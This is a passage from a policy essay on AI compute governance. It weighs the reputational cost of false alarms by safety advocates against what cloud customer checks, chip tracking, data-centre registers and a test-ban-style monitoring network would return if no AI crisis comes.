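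The Centre for Future Generations went further, recommending that participants in the 2024 AI summit in South Korea prohibit developers from publishing the weights of any model trained with 10^25 operations or more. Two months after the summit, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times that many. No known catastrophe has followed from its release. Critics can fairly say that the ban would have deprived university researchers of a useful model and, so far, prevented nothing.

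Each harmless model above the limit looks like another false alarm, so a more cautious threshold gives critics more examples to cite. These proposals were not forecasts, and their supporters could answer that nobody knew in advance which models would be dangerous.

### Motives, money and allies

When a warning proves wrong, people ask who gained from it. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accuses the AI industry of "criti-hype", which means advertising a technology's power by exaggerating its dangers. He extends the accusation to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, so leaving a company does not necessarily protect someone from the charge.

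Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to the accusation of bad faith by pointing out that many of the people giving these warnings have no company to promote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. This is a good answer to the accusation, but sincere people can be wrong, so it does not show that the warnings are accurate.

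Advocates' funding invites similar suspicion. Much of the money for AI safety work has come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so opponents can portray many separate groups as one donor's campaign. Some defenders of open models also complain that well-funded safety groups have pressed officials for bans that most people interested in AI never heard about. Advocates can reply that few other donors were willing to pay for work on a danger that might never arrive, and that receiving funding doesn't make their arguments weaker.

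Other critics think the movement has helped cause what it fears. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the movement's activists have only accelerated AI development. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames exaggerated claims about AI for making governments covet it, and thinks people have overplayed the race with China. He worries that the public will have stopped listening by the time human-level AI arrives.

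Chip controls make this problem worse, because safety advocates and national-security hawks both support them. If no AI crisis comes, the hawks can still defend the controls as a way to compete with China. The safety advocates will have supported a policy that could cost American chipmakers billions of dollars a year, for a reason that proved wrong. If they later want China to join an agreement to slow AI, Beijing may see them as partisans because they supported measures it has denounced.

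The China hawks may also be unreliable partners, since the decision to sell H200 chips to China suggests that the US government will give up an export control to get something else it wants. But safety advocates' support probably added little to controls that the rivalry with China would have produced anyway, and it would be odd to oppose a useful rule because of who else supports it. The damage to the advocates' reputation is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

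### The cost of staying silent

Advocates could protect their reputations by saying nothing until the danger was obvious, but their main argument against waiting is that it would do far more harm if the danger were real. A government cannot build a register of chips or a system of customer checks in the week it discovers it needs one. Experts who had kept quiet would also deservedly lose the public's trust.

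Too many false warnings can do harm. In 2011, almost 80% of tornado warnings around Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and James Spann, a local weather forecaster, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that he had no doubt the false alarms killed people. Forecasters have since accepted more missed storms and shorter notice to reduce false alarms, which may be saving more lives. A missed AI catastrophe could be much worse than a missed tornado, which is a reason to tolerate more false alarms about AI, but not an unlimited number.

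Independent advocates have more to lose by warning too often than AI companies do, because they have little to offer except credibility, while a company still has products to sell. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially "by predicting calamity".

The public can also separate a warning from the people who give it. In September 2026, Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* said that nobody should rely on AI executives' word or let the industry regulate itself. It still described the danger as real and called for strict regulation.

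### Limiting the damage

Stating a probability is one of the few remedies for the cry-wolf effect that researchers have tested. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, warnings worked better when they included the chance of freezing. In another laboratory game, flat advice to take precautions was more vulnerable to the effect because it sounded more certain than it was. Forecasts that gave both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the advantages of each. Advocates of compute governance could similarly say something like "we think there is a 5% chance of needing this within ten years, and it is worth having anyway".

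Advocates could also say in advance what would change their minds. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has recommended that the government monitor models with published weights for signs of risk and restrict them only if the evidence crosses thresholds set in advance. Supporters of checks on large cloud customers could apply the same method in reverse, by promising to back repeal if, after five years, independent tests still found that models of the regulated size gave no real help to someone building a weapon. A sunset clause would hold the government to a similar schedule.

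At least one advocate wrote in early 2025 that it would be fair to say advocates had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within ten years. If no such AI has appeared by 2035, advocates who admit the mistake and help repeal the rules they asked for will have a better claim to be heard the next time.

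## What the measures return when no crisis comes

Compute governance would do some good even without an AI crisis. Checks on cloud customers might stop some ordinary hackers, and tracking would make chips harder to smuggle. These benefits are the B in the premium, C − B. Each dollar of benefit lowers the premium by a dollar, but hardly anyone has measured the benefits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could not put a dollar value on the benefits of the cloud customer checks it proposed in 2024. It also could not establish how many attackers had used American cloud services, because skilled hackers hide their tracks. It was sure that the attacks were very costly, but that harm is only an upper limit on what the checks could save.

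### Fewer criminal accounts

Customer checks would mainly benefit the people and companies that hackers might otherwise attack, since the provider itself suffers little of the harm. A hacker can rent an American server, use it to steal data and move to another server before anyone identifies him. If the provider had verified his name, investigators would have a lead and might find other victims in time to warn them.

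Suppose a serious attack costs its victims $5 million, an invented figure. The government's high estimate of the checks' cost is $171.7 million, so preventing 35 such attacks a year would cover it. That is about one attack for every 52,000 checks, which seems a modest requirement.

But the checks don't help a victim if the hacker rents from a foreign company or uses a stolen identity instead. The President's advisory committee expected the most dangerous groups to evade the checks, as did some commenters on an early version of the proposal in 2021. If nine in ten hackers found another way to attack, providers would have to turn away 350 of them to prevent 35 attacks.

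Cheaper measures might achieve much of the benefit. Some commenters wanted the government to cover only the services that foreign hackers use most. Providers with good programmes against abuse could apply for an exemption, so BIS apparently thought such programmes could be an adequate substitute. A government concerned only with cybercrime could start by requiring them.

### Catching smugglers

Tracking would help the US government enforce export controls that it also wants for military reasons. There seems to be a lot of smuggling to catch. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so servers that travel through Malaysia count as trade between the two only in China's figures.

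Such gaps are common in trade data, and this one includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the average price of servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider far too high for anything but AI hardware. Customs officials can do this kind of analysis with free public data to decide which route to investigate, but they can't use it to identify which company sold the servers or where a particular chip ended up. A location check can help with both.

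In the earlier example, tracking a million chips abroad cost up to $74.6 million a year. If tracking kept 10,000 chips a year from smugglers, it would pay for itself as long as keeping each one out of China was worth at least $7,460 to the United States. That is about a quarter of the price of a $30,000 chip, but nobody has established what the security benefit is worth. The benefit would also be smaller if Chinese companies got computing power another way. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

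Honest buyers could benefit too, if tracking persuaded officials to approve their licences sooner. The 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example would lose about $5.8 million for each month it stood empty, while tracking its roughly 32,000 chips would cost at most $2.4 million a year. But the export controls cause the delay, so this saving counts as a benefit only if the United States would have had those controls anyway.

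A threat may also be cheaper than a tracking system. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. These reactions probably stopped some smuggling without any new device, but they also stopped legitimate business, which tracking might have allowed.

### Counting data centres

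A national register of computing power could help people who plan power stations and transmission lines. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the share will reach between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. The two ends of that range are more than 300 terawatt-hours apart, well above data centres' total use in 2023.

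ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that poor data forces grid operators to plan too cautiously, which raises consumers' bills. A utility would save about $70 million if better data let it postpone a $1 billion power station by a year, assuming a 7% annual cost of capital.

A register of chips would improve Smith and colleagues' estimates, which are based partly on planned shipments of computing equipment, but a government can find out how much electricity data centres use by asking them. On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that about 1,400 sites would spend a total of 12,200 hours on it, at a cost of $1.16 million a year. That is $827 per site. The EIA would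 publish only combined figures, and nobody would have to report what the chips were computing or for whom.

In March the EIA began voluntary trials in three regions, where it had identified 196 companies with data centres (EIA, 2026). Its administrator later described the trials as a step towards a mandatory national survey.

Planners also need to know about proposed data centres, which a register of installed chips cannot cover. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build only one site. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special electricity tariffs that discourage such speculative requests. The US Energy Department wants grid operators to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is cancelled, so they can charge the right customers for new power stations (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections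 from large load costs*).

Energy regulators may find out where most large AI data centres are for their own reasons. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the US federal energy regulator has approved a requirement for utilities to register customers that use 50 megawatts or more. At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, 50 megawatts would power about 16,000 GPUs. The utilities' records reduce the statistical benefit of a separate compute register, but they could also make one cheaper to set up if the law let safety officials use them.

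### Guarding the buildings

Governments can make access to chips depend on better security, as the United States did in its agreement with Qatar. Owners already have good reasons to guard expensive hardware, so the extra benefit comes mainly from protecting others. In a break-in, a customer may lose private data, and an AI developer may lose the weights of a model that cost $190 million to train.

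The theft of a model costs society less than the model cost to train, because the developer still has its copy. The developer loses its lead over a rival, but the rival gains, so much of the loss is a transfer. The loss from sabotage is easier to estimate. If intruders shut down 10,000 chips that rent for $2.74 an hour each, three idle days cost about $2 million. Security that costs $1 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one such shutdown every two years.

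The evidence for a security benefit is weaker than the evidence on smuggling or energy use, because a break-in that guards deter leaves no record. A government could also get this benefit by setting a security standard for large data centres, without tracking chips or identifying customers. Some compute measures, such as remote locks and stored identity records, would make security worse.

### The network that listens for nuclear tests

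Supporters of compute governance can hope that monitoring systems will have uses nobody planned. The best precedent is the worldwide network that countries built to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has 187 signatories but is still not in force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, has built most of the network anyway. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of 321 planned monitoring stations (CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Some stations detect vibrations in the ground or sound waves in the sea and air, and others test the air for radioactive material. CTBTO (2022) describes the system as a one-billion-dollar investment. The organisation's 2026 budget is $139.31 million (CTBTO's *The Organization*), which also pays for work such as preparing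 inspections and persuading states to ratify.

The same instruments detect earthquakes. On 26 December 2004, 78 stations picked up the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami. Several affected countries received the data almost immediately, but India did not, because it had not signed the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* recounts that signatories had already spent years discussing civilian uses of the data with little result. Some thought the data should stay confidential, while others feared the organisation would become a disaster-warning service. Brazil and Argentina worried that the United States would have less reason to ratify the treaty if it could get the data without doing so.

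The tsunami overcame most of these objections. In March 2005 the signatories agreed to a trial, and in August 2008 Japan became the first country to make a formal arrangement (CTBTO). Warning centres in 22 countries now have agreements, and the data can reach them up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources, according to CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*. Scientists also use the network's records to study earthquakes and to track radiation, as they did after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

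The extra cost of sharing was small. In 2005 the organisation expected to spend at least $250,000 a year on supplying raw data, about 0.24% of its $105 million budget, not counting extra staff and hardware.

It is harder to say whether tsunami warnings would justify the whole network. According to UNESCO figures cited by the CTBTO, tsunamis killed more than 260,000 people over the past century, more than 230,000 of them in the 2004 disaster. The other deaths average about 300 a year. If the network's data prevented 1% of those, it would save three lives a year. The table compares the cost per life saved with and without disasters on the scale of 2004.

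| Yearly cost included | Without 2004 (3 lives a year) | With 2004 (26 lives a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the data, $250,000 | $83,000 | $10,000 |
| The whole organisation, $139.31 million | $46 million | $5.4 million |

American agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so sharing the data is well worth the money even if the 1% guess is much too high. The network as a whole would be worth the costs in the table only if disasters like the one in 2004 happened about once a century, and the table leaves out the cost of building the network. A country that wanted only tsunami warnings could instead buy the sea-floor sensors and buoys that EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* describes.

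The network has also done its intended job by detecting North Korea's nuclear tests, so it is not a pure example of a safeguard that nobody needed. Its civilian uses have not made its funding secure. Much of the equipment is ageing, and member states have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027.

### Could compute records find other uses?

The test-ban network found civilian uses because earthquakes and explosions produce similar signals, its stations record continuously around the world, and warning centres already knew how to use the data. Most of the data describes natural events, so sharing it seldom harms anyone. Even so, agreement to share it took years and came only after a catastrophe.

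Compute records contain information about companies and their customers that rivals would want. A cloud provider's records, for example, may reveal which developer is preparing a large model. Publishing only combined totals gives limited protection, because a few companies own most of the chips. If a region has only two operators, each can subtract its own chips from the published total and learn how many the other has. Delaying publication by a few years would protect some secrets but make the figures less useful to planners.

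Some compute data could be shared more easily. Chip owners could pool records of hardware faults, for example, without naming customers or describing their work, and learn sooner that a component tends to fail. Nvidia's location-checking tool already monitors chip health, though, so owners can get part of this benefit without a government register.

Unexpected uses may still appear, as they did for the test-ban network. But people remember that network partly because its data turned out to be useful, so we shouldn't expect the same of every monitoring system. The estimate should include a possible future use only once someone can say who would use the data and for what.

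### Why readiness does not count twice

A register of large data centres has option value as long as nobody knows whether a crisis will come. It lets a government wait for better evidence about AI and still act quickly if that evidence points to danger.

A financial option works the same way. Suppose an investor pays $5 for the right to buy a share at $100 next year. If the share price is $90 then, she lets the option expire and has lost $5. The option was worth something when she bought it, because the price might have risen above $100, but she cannot count that earlier value afterwards and claim to have broken even.

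If no crisis comes, the option to slow AI down is never used. Counting its value as an ordinary benefit would reintroduce the chance of a crisis into a calculation meant to exclude it. It would also make almost any precaution look no-regret, since every precaution has some option value while the danger is uncertain.

The mistake can also change a government's decision beforehand. In the earlier invented example, a $2 billion measure would avert $100 billion of losses in a crisis. If the chance of a crisis is 1%, the expected protection is worth $1 billion. That $1 billion is already the value of being ready, but an advocate might add it again under another name.

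| Billions of dollars | Correct account | Readiness counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benefits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected protection in a crisis | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Option value" of being ready | – | 1.0 |
| Cost | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Net result | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The measure is a bad buy at those odds, and counting readiness twice makes it look like a good one.

Readiness has some benefits even when no crisis comes. A worried government might skip a broad, expensive rule because it already has a narrow one. On the earlier estimates, checking only the largest cloud customers instead of imposing the whole 2024 proposal could save about $165 million a year. That saving counts only if the government would otherwise have imposed the broader rule.

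A register might also help in an emergency unrelated to dangerous AI, such as an earthquake that stops chip production in Taiwan. If such an earthquake had a 1% chance of happening each year and the register would reduce the damage by $500 million, this use would be worth $5 million a year. This counts as an ordinary benefit because the no-crisis case rules out only AI crises.
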